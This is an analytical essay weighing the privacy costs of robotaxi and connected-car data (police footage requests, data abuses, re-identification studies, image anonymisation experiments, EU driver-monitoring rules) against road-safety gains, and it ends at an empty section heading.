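Waymo seems to refuse informal requests. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) describes crashes around Phoenix in which another driver hit a Waymo and fled, and police asked for video but never received it. In Chandler in 2023, a passenger photographed the fleeing car's number plate, but the case still went inactive. Of the 88 Waymo crashes reported to police in the area between September 2020 and December 2024, 43 were hit-and-runs. In these cases, a rule meant to protect privacy mainly protected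 people who had fled a crash. A former prosecutor and the robotics professor Missy Cummings suspect another motive, that Waymo wants to hide faults in its cars' driving, but neither offered evidence.

Waymo was more forthcoming after the fatal motorcycle crash in Tempe in September 2025. The driver of the second vehicle that hit the rider reportedly fled, and Waymo says it gave police that vehicle's number plate, according to Particle.news' *Motorcyclist Dies After Tempe Crash Involving Waymo Robotaxi and Hit-and-Run*.

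Even with a warrant, police may find that the video has been deleted. Early in 2026 a thief took a Waymo to a yoga studio in San Francisco, stole men's shorts and left in the same car. Police served their warrant in April. By then Waymo had deleted the cabin video, the faces in the outside video were blurred, and the account details did not lead to a suspect. Carscoops suggests that the thief may have used stolen credentials or a burner phone. The dates imply that Waymo kept this cabin video for no more than about four months. Deleting the video helped the thief, but it also protects other passengers from later searches.

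Safety regulators also ask for footage. Arizona Digital Free Press reported that in 2024, while investigating Waymo's collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, NHTSA asked the company for video of every incident. Such requests are much more closely related to preventing deaths than requests made in a burglary investigation.

How often police request Waymo's recordings is unknown, because Google's published figures combine requests about Waymo with requests about all its other services. Neuman reports that governments worldwide made nearly 290,000 requests across all its services in the first half of 2025, and that Google disclosed some information in more than 80% of cases.

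### When Waymo calls the police

On July 6, 2026, two 15-year-olds were riding in a Waymo car in San Mateo, California, allegedly drinking alcohol and shooting water-bead guns. Waymo alerted the police itself, and the car waited in a parking lot until they arrived, according to Police1's *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (2026). A police spokesperson told Neuman that officers carried out a high-risk traffic stop because the call was about a "firearm" fired from a moving vehicle by people who might be drunk. Officers released the teenagers to their parents without arresting them, and the department then posted on Facebook: "Parents do you know where your teens are? @waymo does!" Police said that any charges would depend on what the cabin video showed.

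According to the police, Waymo's systems detected the behaviour. Under the procedure Waymo filed in California, support staff who see or hear possible criminal behaviour during a trip end the trip, let the car pull over somewhere safe and call 911. Waymo did not answer NPR's questions, so it is unclear whether software or a person raised the alarm first. This matters because software could check every trip, while staff can look at only a few.

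The warrant requirement did not protect these passengers because it applies to police requests, not to reports Waymo chooses to make. The company's privacy policy allows it to disclose information to protect people's safety or its own property. A human taxi driver who thought a passenger was firing a gun would also have called the police, and the spokesperson pointed out that the teenagers could have left the car before officers came. But the guns were toys, and a driver in the front seat might have been better able to see that.

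### Data from cars with human drivers

The best-documented abuses of car data involve ordinary cars driven by their owners. The manufacturers held camera video and precise locations, much as a robotaxi company does.

Tesla collects video from its customers' cars to train its driver-assistance software. Reuters reported in April 2023 that groups of Tesla employees had shared customers' videos and images on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. The recordings included crashes, road-rage incidents and a naked man walking up to a car. Reuters interviewed nine former employees for the story, and Tesla did not respond to its questions. Tesla had assured customers that camera recordings stayed anonymous, but seven of the former employees said their software could show where a recording was made, which might reveal where the owner lived. Staff who review footage at any robotaxi company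 could share it in the same way, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that General Motors and its subsidiary OnStar had collected drivers' precise locations as often as every three seconds, along with records of hard braking and speeding, and had sold the data without proper consent. The buyers included consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used to set prices and refuse cover. The Commission's order, final since January 2026, bars GM from giving such data to those agencies for five years. GM had gathered some of the data through a feature that it marketed as a way for drivers to assess their own habits, and that could plausibly have made people safer. This is an example of function creep, the later use of data for purposes other than the one they were collected for.

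In December 2024 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, had mistakenly left data from about 800,000 electric cars in poorly secured cloud storage for months. The data included locations for roughly 460,000 of the cars, some accurate to within about ten centimetres. Anyone who found the files could have matched many cars to their owners' names, and journalists traced the movements of politicians. A whistleblower had alerted the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, which warned the company, and Cariad fixed the flaw. The company said it had no evidence that anyone else had accessed the data.

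A similar leak of a robotaxi fleet's locations would reveal less on its own. A private car mostly goes where its owner goes, whereas a robotaxi carries dozens of strangers and its route alone identifies none of them. But the operator also has trip records showing who was in the car, and a leak of both would cover every regular rider in a city.

### A robotaxi compared with a taxi that has a camera

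Bruce Schneier compares watching passengers through a robotaxi's cameras to a taxi driver watching them in the mirror. He also told Neuman that most Uber cars have a camera recording the back seat. Uber allows drivers to install these cameras.

| | Robotaxi | Ride-hail car with a driver's camera | Taxi hailed on the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip record with the passenger's name | Yes | Yes | No, if the passenger pays in cash |
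| Cabin video | On trips generally | If the driver has installed a camera | Depends on the city and the owner |
| Video of the street | In every direction | Usually the road ahead, if any | Usually the road ahead, if any |
| Who holds the video | The operating company | Usually the driver | Usually the driver or the taxi firm |
| Who decides to call the police | Remote staff, perhaps prompted by software | The driver | The driver |

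Someone who switches from an Uber with a camera to a Waymo therefore gives up little extra privacy as a passenger, because both companies know who travelled where and a camera films the ride in either car. Someone who used to hail taxis and pay cash gives up much more. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told Neuman that a car feels private when no one else is in it, so passengers may be less guarded in a robotaxi even though the cameras are on.

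Drivers' recordings are stored on thousands of separate devices, so they are hard to search or steal in bulk. A robotaxi company can search its whole archive at once, and so can anyone who breaks into it or obtains a broad enough court order. But a company with lawyers can also refuse an officer's informal request, as Waymo did around Phoenix, whereas a driver at the roadside might have handed over the memory card.

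A robotaxi intrudes more on people outside the car than a taxi with a dashcam does. A dashcam records what is in front of one taxi, and the driver often overwrites the footage within days. A Waymo films in every direction, even on the many miles it drives with nobody on board.

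## What harm does a diffuse loss of privacy do?

The privacy loss from automated driving is a diffuse harm, spread over very many people who each lose little or face only a small risk. A pedestrian whom a robotaxi films on the way to work usually notices nothing, and usually nothing comes of it. Police record each road death and governments add the deaths up every year, but nobody keeps a tally of privacy losses, and they are easy to treat as zero next to 1.16 million deaths a year.

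That impression comes partly from treating four different effects as one. Everyone the cars film may lose a little. A few people may suffer grave harm because of a recording, such as stalking, wrongful arrest or persecution. People may behave differently when they think someone is watching. And whoever holds the records gains power over the people in them. There is strong evidence that location records can identify people, and weaker evidence that people change what they do when they think they are watched. The evidence is weakest on how much power the records confer.

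### A small loss to everyone filmed

In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011), the legal scholar Ryan Calo divides privacy harms into two kinds. A subjective harm is the perception of unwanted observation, such as the unease of someone who thinks a landlord is listening. An objective harm is the use of information against the person it concerns, when that person did not expect the use or had no choice about it. Calo compares the two to assault, which in law is the fear of unwanted contact, and battery, which is the contact itself.

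On this account, a pedestrian who does not notice or mind a robotaxi's cameras suffers no harm unless someone later uses the footage against them. Calo even questions whether a hidden Peeping Tom does any harm if the victim never finds out. Oddly, this means that a company could reduce the harm by disguising its cameras, and a journalist who explained the cameras to the public would increase it. On Nissenbaum's account, the pedestrian has lost privacy whether or not they notice or mind the cameras, though it is hard to say how much.

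Calo proposes measuring subjective harm by how strongly people object to being observed and how much observation they perceive. He thinks people implicitly accept being seen in public, but that extensive camera surveillance of the streets could still be harmful. By that measure, a single passing robotaxi does most people almost no harm, but a fleet that passes every few minutes does more.

The law professor William Simon, writing in *Boston Review*, doubts that even this is a loss. He cites the urbanist Jane Jacobs, who thought that "eyes on the street" made city life safer and freer, because strangers would step in to protect one another but not judge harmless behaviour. Simon concedes that electronic surveillance is not quite the same, but thinks it can offer a similar mix of protection and indifference. The comparison works for footage that nobody looks at, but less well once staff, police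 or a court can replay it.

In *Privacy Harms* (2022), Citron and Solove, two American law professors, answer the sceptic by arguing that small harms add up. One person may suffer the same small harm from many companies, as when one unwanted email becomes hundreds. Or one company may do a tiny harm to each of millions of people, which they consider a substantial harm to society. A thought experiment in moral philosophy shows that these two arguments are not equally convincing.

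### Parfit's harmless torturers

Derek Parfit devised the harmless torturers thought experiment in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Jeff McMahan restates it in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (2021). A thousand torturers each have a button. When the "traditional torturers" press theirs, each gives one victim a thousand simultaneous shocks. No single shock can be felt, but together they cause eight hours of agony. When the "harmless torturers" press theirs, each gives one imperceptible shock to every one of the thousand victims. The victims suffer the same agony, although no torturer has made any of them feel worse. Parfit concludes that the harmless torturers act just as wrongly as the traditional ones.

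He gives two possible reasons. Pain may get worse too slightly to notice, in which case each harmless torturer inflicts a lot of suffering in thousands of tiny amounts. Anyone who denies that pain can get worse without being noticed can instead blame the torturers for what they do together.

Parfit supports the idea that a harm can be unnoticeable with a case about thirst. A thousand wounded men share water from a cart, and donors each add a pint, one after another. Each donation gives each man a thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. If an unnoticeable change were no change, his thirst would be as bad after the nine-hundredth donation as after the first, which is absurd.

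McMahan accepts Parfit's verdict but adds a case that limits it. A thousand "inflictors" each give a barely perceptible shock to a thousand people, and no two inflictors share a victim, so a million people each feel one faint pain. Each inflictor causes as much pain in total as each of Parfit's harmless torturers. McMahan still thinks the inflictors do less wrong, even if each had five thousand victims, because none of them contributes to anyone's agony. He argues that how wrong an act is depends partly on how badly off its victims end up.

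A robotaxi fleet that films a million strangers once each resembles the inflictors. The strangers' losses add up to a large number, but none of them suffers a serious harm. The fleet resembles the harmless torturers only if recordings of the same people accumulate, either because its cars pass them daily or because someone combines its footage with phone data, doorbell camera footage and other fleets' recordings.

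A common defence of new cameras is that people are already on camera everywhere. Parfit and McMahan both think it is wrong to add a tiny shock to pain that a victim is already suffering from another source. If they are right and the same holds for privacy, existing surveillance makes a new fleet's contribution worse. The analogy fails at the extreme, because one more camera reveals almost nothing new about someone whose movements are already recorded everywhere.

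Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agrees with Parfit's conclusion but rejects his arguments for it. The torturers in his example know exactly what all the buttons do together, but in real cases people seldom know which acts combine to cause an injury, and each contributor can say that the others may never have acted. She cites the roughly 400,000 American servicemen whom nuclear tests exposed to fallout between 1951 and 1962. Thousands of them or their survivors claimed that radiation had caused injuries and deaths, but courts had awarded benefits to only ten men, because claimants could not prove all the exposures that together did the damage.

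She would therefore judge each act by how much it raises the risk of harm. This approach suits camera data because a company whose footage helped a stalker could argue that it held only part of the information. She also describes a Michigan case about the drug DES in which nobody could trace a victim's injury to a particular manufacturer. The court made each manufacturer pay according to its market share.

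### A small chance of grave harm

A loss of privacy can lead to someone's death. Calo cites a 2003 New Hampshire case in which a stalker bought a woman's work address from a data broker and killed her. No evidence suggests that such deaths are nearly as common as road deaths, but both belong in the same count. Of the reported robotaxi incidents, the police stop in San Mateo probably came closest to grave harm, when officers expecting a firearm found two teenagers with toy guns.

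Writers disagree about whether a risk of this kind is itself a harm. Calo says it is not. He would count a killing as a harm, but not the danger of being killed. Citron and Solove want courts to take risk seriously, because the damage from a disclosure depends on what later holders do with the data, which may not be clear for years.

A fair comparison with road safety should count the risk of harm from lost privacy, because the benefit of automated driving is also a change in risk. At the 2025 death toll, the average American's chance of dying on the road is about 1 in 9,300 a year. If automated cars did all the driving and cut deaths by 80%, that chance would fall by about 1 in 11,600, though nobody could identify the people saved. A comparison that counts this small gain for everybody should also count a small rise in everybody's chance of being stalked or persecuted, even if that rise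 turns out to be much smaller than the fall in road risk.

How much smaller depends partly on how easily someone can connect a record with a person. Companies often say they remove names from location data before sharing it. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues tested how much protection this gives, using the mobile-phone records of 1.5 million people, and found that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of them.

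Khaled El Emam, a specialist in anonymising data, objected that the dataset was too small. He estimated that in a file of about 20 million people, four points would single out only about 1%. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye replied to him in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021). They drew random samples of different sizes from three months of phone records for a million people, and found that the share of unique trails fell slowly as the sample grew. In the full million, two points singled out 69% of people, three points 93% and four points 98%.

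They then used a statistical model to estimate the share of people who could be singled out in a country of 60 million, and got 93% with four points. To check the model, they also calculated a minimum. The share falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows, so a straight line that continues the latest rate of fall must lie below the true curve. That line gives a minimum of 22% with four points and 87% with five. El Emam's method underestimated the share on the same records. Given the result for 200,000 people, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the true figure was about 70%.

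To link a unique trail to a name, someone needs the file and must already know a few places where the person was. For a robotaxi rider, very little knowledge could be enough. Each trip has a start and an end, each with a place and a time, so two trips give four points. A former partner who knew about two rides could probably find the rider's account in a file without names and then see all the rider's other trips.

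Disguising location data is harder than it looks. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, examined a public dataset of 100,000 people's movements in Japan over 75 days. The publishers had replaced real coordinates with squares on an unlabelled grid and real dates with day numbers. The researchers compared the crowding on the grid with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, trying every flip and quarter-turn of the grid, and found an almost perfect match with Nagoya.

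Next they looked for weekdays on which people did not commute. They found five, and all five fell on national holidays only if the data began on 15 September 2019. That made day 27, when movement collapsed, the day of Typhoon Hagibis. They had recovered places and dates, though naming anyone would still take outside knowledge. They also tried three ways of blurring the data. With each, settings strong enough to protect people made the data useless for research, and weaker settings left most of the leak in place.

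Taxi records have already caused this kind of trouble. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*, a paper on the same Japanese dataset, describes how people identified individual cabs after New York's taxi trip data became public. Paparazzi photographs often showed a cab's number, so anyone could look up where a celebrity had gone. Robotaxis carry number plates too, so photographs of them could be matched to trip records in the same way. An operator can avoid this danger by never releasing its trip records, but they could still be stolen or obtained by court order.

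### Changes in behaviour

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people avoid doing something lawful because they fear the consequences. Calo cites an experiment in which shoppers buying embarrassing products felt more discomfort when a dummy camera pointed at the till. He also cites the finding that people pay more into an honesty box for coffee when a picture of eyes hangs above it. But two meta-analyses that Northover and colleagues published in 2017 found that pictures of eyes had no overall effect on generosity.

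The best-known real-life evidence is a study of Wikipedia by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, *Chilling Effects* (2016). In June 2013 newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's disclosures about internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney took 48 topics that the Department of Homeland Security said it tracked on social media, such as al-Qaeda and dirty bombs, and counted monthly views of the matching articles. Views had been growing over the 16 months before the disclosures, according to The Express Tribune's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds*. Afterwards they fell by nearly 30%, and by more for the topics that survey respondents had rated especially sensitive, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from Penney's research group.

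Comparing averages before and after June 2013 would miss any existing trend, so Penney also fitted one trend line to the months before and another to the months after, and measured the gap between the lines where one period ended and the other began. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, reports that this method showed an immediate drop of more than 30%. Penney ran the same analysis on overall Wikipedia traffic to check that the drop was not part of a site-wide decline.

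Two months before the disclosures, bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people. An attack like that sends readers to articles about terrorism, so some of the fall in June may have been that interest fading. The Signpost also notes that combined counts for phones and computers go back only to 2015, so a series from 2013 may miss readers who had moved to their phones, although a gradual move would not explain a sudden drop. The harm from each lost page view is also hard to judge, because a student who dropped an essay on dirty bombs lost more than someone who gave up idle reading about them.

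The larger problem is that the Wikipedia result may not apply to cars. Wikipedia's readers had just learned that a powerful government agency might be watching what they read about terrorism, whereas a pedestrian knows only that a taxi company has cameras. The nearest parallel on the street is the vandalism of Waymos during the 2025 Los Angeles protests, which suggests what some protesters feared but does not show whether anyone stayed at home.

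More recent work broadens the idea of chilling effects but doesn't settle how large they are. In a 2025 book, also called *Chilling Effects*, Penney argues that people who feel watched mostly conform to what they think others expect, and that fear of punishment is only part of the explanation. If so, cameras could make people more conformist even where nobody would ever punish them. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025), a study of how people experience privacy incidents, cites research showing that people experience the harms very differently from how legal categories describe them. Counts of page views or lawsuits would then miss part of the effect.

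Simon argues that surveillance can also have a "warming effect". When it helps enforce the law, people may speak and move about more freely because they are less afraid of one another. Safer cars could have the same effect if parents let children walk to school on streets where cars reliably brake for them. A fair estimate of how robotaxis change behaviour would have to include both chilling and warming effects.

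### Power and the common good

Neil McBride (2018), in *Driverless cars offer new forms of control*, thinks the debate about driverless cars has missed the main issue of who controls them. Whoever runs the system knows where each passenger is going and can reroute or stop the car. He warns that a dictatorship could keep people from a demonstration or from church. Most of this was prediction in 2018, but the San Mateo stop showed that the basic ability now exists.

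Simon replies that recording can also restrain the powerful. Prisoners' advocates ask for more cameras in prisons, and body cameras produce evidence against the police. He adds that surveillance of everybody spreads its burdens more fairly than stop-and-frisk policing, which falls heavily on black Americans, and that people will protest more effectively if everyone is affected. These are good points when the weaker side can obtain the records, but robotaxi footage mostly stays with the company. Simon also finds many examples of serious harm from private abuse of digital information, and few from abuse by governments, so his scepticism is little reason to worry less about a private archive.

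The political scientist Priscilla Regan offers an explanation of why any list of individual losses omits such effects. *Privacy as a Common Good in the Digital World* (1999) describes three ways privacy matters to society. It is a common value, because everyone wants some of it. It is a public value, because democracy needs people who can talk and organise without being monitored. And it is becoming a collective value, because technology makes it hard for anyone to have privacy unless everyone has a minimum of it. Regan compares privacy to clean air, which one person cannot have alone.

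Privacy's public value is the hardest to see by looking at what each person loses. Suppose that sources stop meeting journalists because cars record every street near the newspaper's office. Each source loses a conversation, but the rest of the public, including people who have never minded cameras, loses the stories that would have come from it.

Regan's example of the collective value of privacy is a shopping mall. A shopper who wants privacy can pay cash, come at odd hours or dress inconspicuously without reducing anyone else's choices. People can see roughly how much privacy the mall allows. On the internet, hidden systems record everyone by default, and avoiding them takes effort and knowledge. Cars that film in every direction make the street somewhat more like the internet. A pedestrian can see the car but cannot know how long the company will keep the video or who will search it,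 and has no separate pavement to use to avoid being filmed.

Regan argued in *Legislating Privacy* (1995) that treating privacy only as an individual right was a poor basis for policy. Treating it as a common good as well, however, makes it easier to limit. In *Why Privacy Isn't Merely an Individual Right* (2011), Solove quotes the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who holds that privacy "does not trump all other rights or concerns for the common good", and safe roads are also a common good. Regan's account gives privacy much more weight than a sum of small annoyances would have, but it doesn't let anyone veto a policy on privacy grounds.

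### Concrete harm and the Supreme Court

American law strongly supports the sceptic. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit bureau TransUnion had marked people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers whenever their first and last names matched an entry on a government list. Sergio Ramirez found out when a car dealer refused to sell him a car, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to outside businesses. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that only these people had suffered the "concrete harm" that a federal lawsuit for damages requires. The majority compared the other 6,332 false alerts, which had stayed in TransUnion's files, to an insulting letter that the writer never sends.

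Most robotaxi footage is in the same position, since nobody outside the company ever sees it. The Court accepted that a serious risk of future harm can justify an order to stop a practice, but it would not award damages for a risk that had not materialised and had not harmed the plaintiffs in some other way.

Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, pointed out that TransUnion had sent out nearly a quarter of the alerts in only seven months, which he considered enough risk. Citron and Solove object that the Court overrode Congress, which had given consumers a right to sue. Paying a billion people a few cents each would do little for any of them and might bankrupt the company, so judges have a practical reason to find that nobody was harmed. Citron and Solove argue that if the purpose of a lawsuit is to deter companies from breaking the law, the plaintiffs should not have to prove harm.

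The ruling is also too narrow to establish the sceptic's view. It governs who may sue in federal court, and state courts generally have no such requirement. It also does not bind the Federal Trade Commission in the same way. Under the Commission's policy on unfair business practices, an injury can be substantial if it does a small harm to a large number of people.

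## Does saving the lives require losing the privacy?

The argument that road safety outweighs privacy assumes that we can't prevent as many deaths without losing as much privacy. This could be false. Robotaxi companies might be able to run equally safe cars while storing and sharing much less data, or a country might save as many lives by other means, such as lower speeds and safer streets.

The first possibility depends on the marginal safety gain of each use of data, meaning the safety that use adds. Suppose a fleet prevents 100 deaths a year and would prevent 99 if the operator deleted cabin video after a day. The marginal safety gain from keeping the video longer is then one life a year. An operator that cites all 100 lives to defend keeping the video longer is counting 99 that it would save anyway.

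### Seeing the road

Live camera images provide by far the largest marginal safety gain, because a car that cannot detect a red light cannot drive in a city. They also do little harm to privacy if nobody keeps them. The car doesn't need to keep them, because it plans its movements from the software's description of each scene, such as a pedestrian 12 metres ahead walking left.

Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, recommend building in privacy at this early stage. The car would process video on board instead of sending the raw footage to the company, either by reducing each image to labelled areas of road, vehicle and person or by obscuring the people in it. This takes computing power and makes it harder for engineers to find out later what the software overlooked, because its description leaves out whatever it missed. Curran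 and colleagues list as an open question whether a car can protect the privacy of the people around it without driving any worse.

A more radical design removes identifying detail before the camera records it. *On the Design of Privacy-Aware Cameras*, a 2022 study, simulates a camera meant to keep software from reading number plates while still letting it distinguish roads, cars and people. No thief or court could recover a plate that the camera never captured clearly. But a robotaxi also has to read temporary road signs, and a lens that blurs plates would probably blur the small lettering on those signs.

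### Training the software

Companies have a stronger reason to keep video for training. Curran and colleagues describe a "find-and-fix" approach, in which developers correct the software as new crash scenarios turn up. More data usually improves the software, so developers gain by collecting as much as they can. The gain from each extra hour of video probably shrinks as the archive grows, since most hours show ordinary traffic. A company could therefore keep the rare scenes and delete the rest.

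Training requires pictures of people, but it may not require recognisable faces. Several research groups have tested this by training software on images with blurred faces, then testing it on unaltered images, because a car's cameras will record unblurred faces. An early study, *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), used general photographs. Training on blurred faces lowered the software's accuracy at naming what a photograph showed by an average of 0.67 percentage points.

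Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, ran the test on two collections of street images, Cityscapes and BDD100K. They blurred faces, covered them with a grey patch, or replaced them with computer-generated ones, then did the same to whole bodies. They trained each detector three times to see how much the results varied by chance. The *Zenseact Open Dataset* (2023), a collection of 100,000 images from 14 European countries, includes a similar test with two detectors, in which faces and number plates were altered. Mirlach, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *R-LiViT*, blurred 5,122 faces, plates and other markings by hand in images from roadside cameras at three German junctions.

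The table gives each detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when the detector finds more objects, places them more accurately and raises fewer false alarms.

| Images | Original | Faces blurred | Faces replaced | Whole bodies blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, people (Hukkelås and Lindseth) | 35.0 | 34.9 | 35.0 | 2.1 |
| BDD100K, people (Hukkelås and Lindseth) | 32.0 | 31.7 | 31.6 | 0.5 |
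| *Zenseact Open Dataset*, all road users, first detector | 30.23 | 30.17 | 30.28 | not tested |
| *Zenseact Open Dataset*, all road users, second detector | 33.62 | 33.67 | 33.74 | not tested |
| Roadside cameras, people (Mirlach and colleagues) | 37.65 | 37.55 | not tested | not tested |

Blurring faces changed the score by 0.3 points or less, partly because street images show few faces clearly. A face detector found faces on only a quarter of the people in Cityscapes and 7% of those in BDD100K, so the software must learn to recognise pedestrians mainly by their bodies. Blurring whole bodies therefore ruined the detectors' accuracy. Replacing them with computer-generated bodies brought the Cityscapes score back only to about 21, but *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that a newer generator caused no loss in detecting people.

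Some experiments found that blurring makes recognition worse. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (2026) summarises an earlier Cityscapes test in which blurring and cropping made software significantly worse at recognising pedestrians but hardly affected its recognition of vehicles. In *LDFA* (2023), simple methods such as blurring lowered the score for people by 0.6% on average, and methods that generate new faces lowered it by 0.13%. The losses were larger for riders, who take up about a tenth as many pixels in Cityscapes as people on foot. Cyclists and motorcyclists are among the road users most likely to die in a crash, so a small average loss could hide a more serious one.

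Blurring does more damage when software has to work out a person's posture or where they are looking, which helps a car predict whether they are about to step into the road. Hukkelås and Lindseth also trained software to locate joints and facial features in general photographs. Its score fell from 65.2 to 53.5 with blurred faces and to 60.6 with generated ones.

Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026), in *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, found the same pattern in street images. They ran pose-reading software on the original and altered images and scored how closely the readings matched. On their own recordings, the score was 54.1 with blurred heads and 79.6 with generated heads that faced the same way as the originals.

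They also tested how well each method hid people's identities by having face-recognition software match every altered face against a gallery of the originals. The software picked the right original for 4.0% of faces after blurring, 6.2% after their own replacement method, and 64.9% after their reproduction of LDFA, the method that had done so little damage to training. Some of LDFA's earlier success at preserving useful detail may therefore have come from preserving people's identities.

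Blurring also depends on finding every face first. Buettner and colleagues' tool protected 97.8% of faces and 95.5% of plates in a public set of driving images, and most of the faces it missed were under eight pixels wide, which they consider too small to identify. On their own recordings, EgoBlur, a widely available tool, protected only 43% of faces and 41% of plates at its default setting. Their tool needs about three seconds per image on one powerful graphics card. Processing an hour of video from one camera at ten images a second would take 30 hours, so a company using the tool could realistically process only the clips it had chosen to keep.

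A person can be identifiable even when their face is perfectly blurred. Hukkelås and Lindseth list gait, clothing and body shape as clues, and Buettner and colleagues list company names and phone numbers on vans. Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* that whether some details identify a person depends on the setting, which makes them hard to remove with fixed rules. For example, a neighbour might easily recognise a blurred figure leaving a particular front door at eight every morning.

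None of these experiments measured crashes, and none tested a robotaxi company's own software, which also uses lidar that blurring does not affect. They suggest that recognisable faces add very little to a car's ability to detect pedestrians. They leave more doubt about whether faces help a car predict what pedestrians will do, so a company might reasonably want to keep a small set of unblurred images for that purpose.

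Another option is to leave the images in the car. In federated learning, which *A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Computing in the Automotive Domain* (2025) covers, each car trains a copy of the software on its own data, and a central server combines the changes. But nobody can look at the images to label or check them, so the method suits cases where the car can check its own results. For example, it can predict where a cyclist will go and then compare that with the path the cyclist took.

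### Keeping and sharing recordings

Crash recordings can help engineers find out what went wrong without identifying anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires new vehicles to carry an event data recorder, which stores the car's speed, braking, position and tilt just before, during and just after a collision. Drivers cannot turn it off, but the data must be anonymous, and national authorities may use them only for accident research and analysis.

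Such a recorder cannot show that a pedestrian stepped out from behind a van, so a robotaxi company also needs video of its crashes, though very little. If Waymo's cars averaged 15 miles per hour, they drove their 271.3 million driverless miles in about 18 million hours. One minute of video around each of their roughly 180 injury crashes would total about three hours. Even a million one-minute clips of near misses and unusual scenes would cover less than 0.1% of the driving.

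Deleting everything else after a few weeks would make some faults harder to investigate, because they look like normal driving at the time. For example, an engineer who wanted to know when Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses might have had to search months of video from trips on which nothing seemed to go wrong. The company could keep the software's descriptions of each scene for longer than the images, but that helps only if the software had recognised the bus. Keeping a small random sample of blurred video would solve part of this problem.

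A company can protect the data it keeps by limiting access to it. It can require a stated reason for every viewing, log who looked, and let only a small team see unblurred originals. These limits take staff time and slow investigations a little. They would have made it harder for Tesla's employees to pass customers' videos around, but unlike deletion, they don't protect the data from a court order.

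Cabin video adds little to safe driving. Henry Liu, the Michigan engineer, suggested to Zipper that robotaxi passengers may skip their seat belts because they assume a driverless car makes them unnecessary, and earlier studies found that ride-hail passengers buckle up less often than people in private cars. A camera could check for this, but so can a sensor in the buckle. A camera could also help staff send an ambulance, even if it turned on only after a crash or a call for help. The video from the San Francisco yoga-studio theft was gone within about four months, so Waymo evidently does not need to keep such video for long to run its service.

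Answering police requests for footage does not change how a car drives, but it may save some lives indirectly. A driver who has injured someone has less reason to flee if they expect a passing robotaxi to have filmed their number plate. Requiring a warrant keeps most of this benefit if the company saves the relevant clip from routine deletion as soon as police ask for it, then hands it over once a judge has agreed.

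Targeted advertising does not directly improve safety. Advertising income might make rides cheaper, but cheaper rides could either raise or lower deaths. They might draw more people away from driving themselves, but they also draw people off buses and trains and add to total driving. Waymo has said it has no plans to use riders' data for targeted advertisements, so a ban on them would not take away income it is counting on.

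### Cameras that watch the driver

Driver monitoring is a harder case for privacy because it improves safety by watching the driver. Since 7 July 2026 all new cars and vans in the EU have had to include a system that warns distracted drivers, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). France's Service Public describes a camera behind the steering wheel that triggers a sound when the driver is inattentive, though the rule does not require a particular technology. The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* calls the camera the most contentious part of the new rules.

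The possible benefit is large. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), which sets the technical rules, estimates that distraction causes between 10% and 30% of crashes in Europe. Monash University's *Driver monitoring technology could prevent thousands of serious road injuries* reports a forecast that, in the Australian state of Victoria, cameras linked to the car's other safety systems could prevent or soften nearly 40,000 serious-injury crashes over 30 years. The researchers put the savings at 13 billion Australian dollars and the cost at about 0.6 billion. These projections depend on how well the warnings work, and they assume the systems can also stop the car if the driver does not respond.

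Most drivers who have such a camera seem to accept it. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025) describes a survey of nearly 3,500 Subaru owners in which 87% said they kept the camera on for most or all of their driving, although most also reported occasional false alarms. These owners had chosen to buy a Subaru, so drivers who get the camera because the law requires it may be less willing to accept it.

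EU rules allow a car to monitor its driver but limit the data it can keep. Under the 2019 regulation, the system may not keep more data than it needs to work, must delete them immediately after use, and may never share them with third parties. The European Commission also forbids the system to identify the driver. For drowsiness, the EU defines a warning system that assesses alertness by analysing the vehicle's systems, and the IIHS survey report describes simpler products that rely on steering patterns and lane drift. Where these methods work as well as a camera, there is less reason to point one at the driver's face.

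Drivers could still doubt the promise, since the camera stays in the car and a later law or software update could change what it does. General Motors' sale of driving records is one reason to doubt it. But the EU rules show that a safety measure can require constant monitoring without creating an archive. A robotaxi could likewise process most of what its sensors detect on the pavement without storing it.

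Fully automated cars do not need to watch a driver, and the regulation exempts them from its rules on monitoring whether a driver is available. Automated driving could therefore reduce surveillance inside private cars, unless carmakers keep cabin cameras for other purposes, as robotaxi companies do.

### Other ways to save the lives

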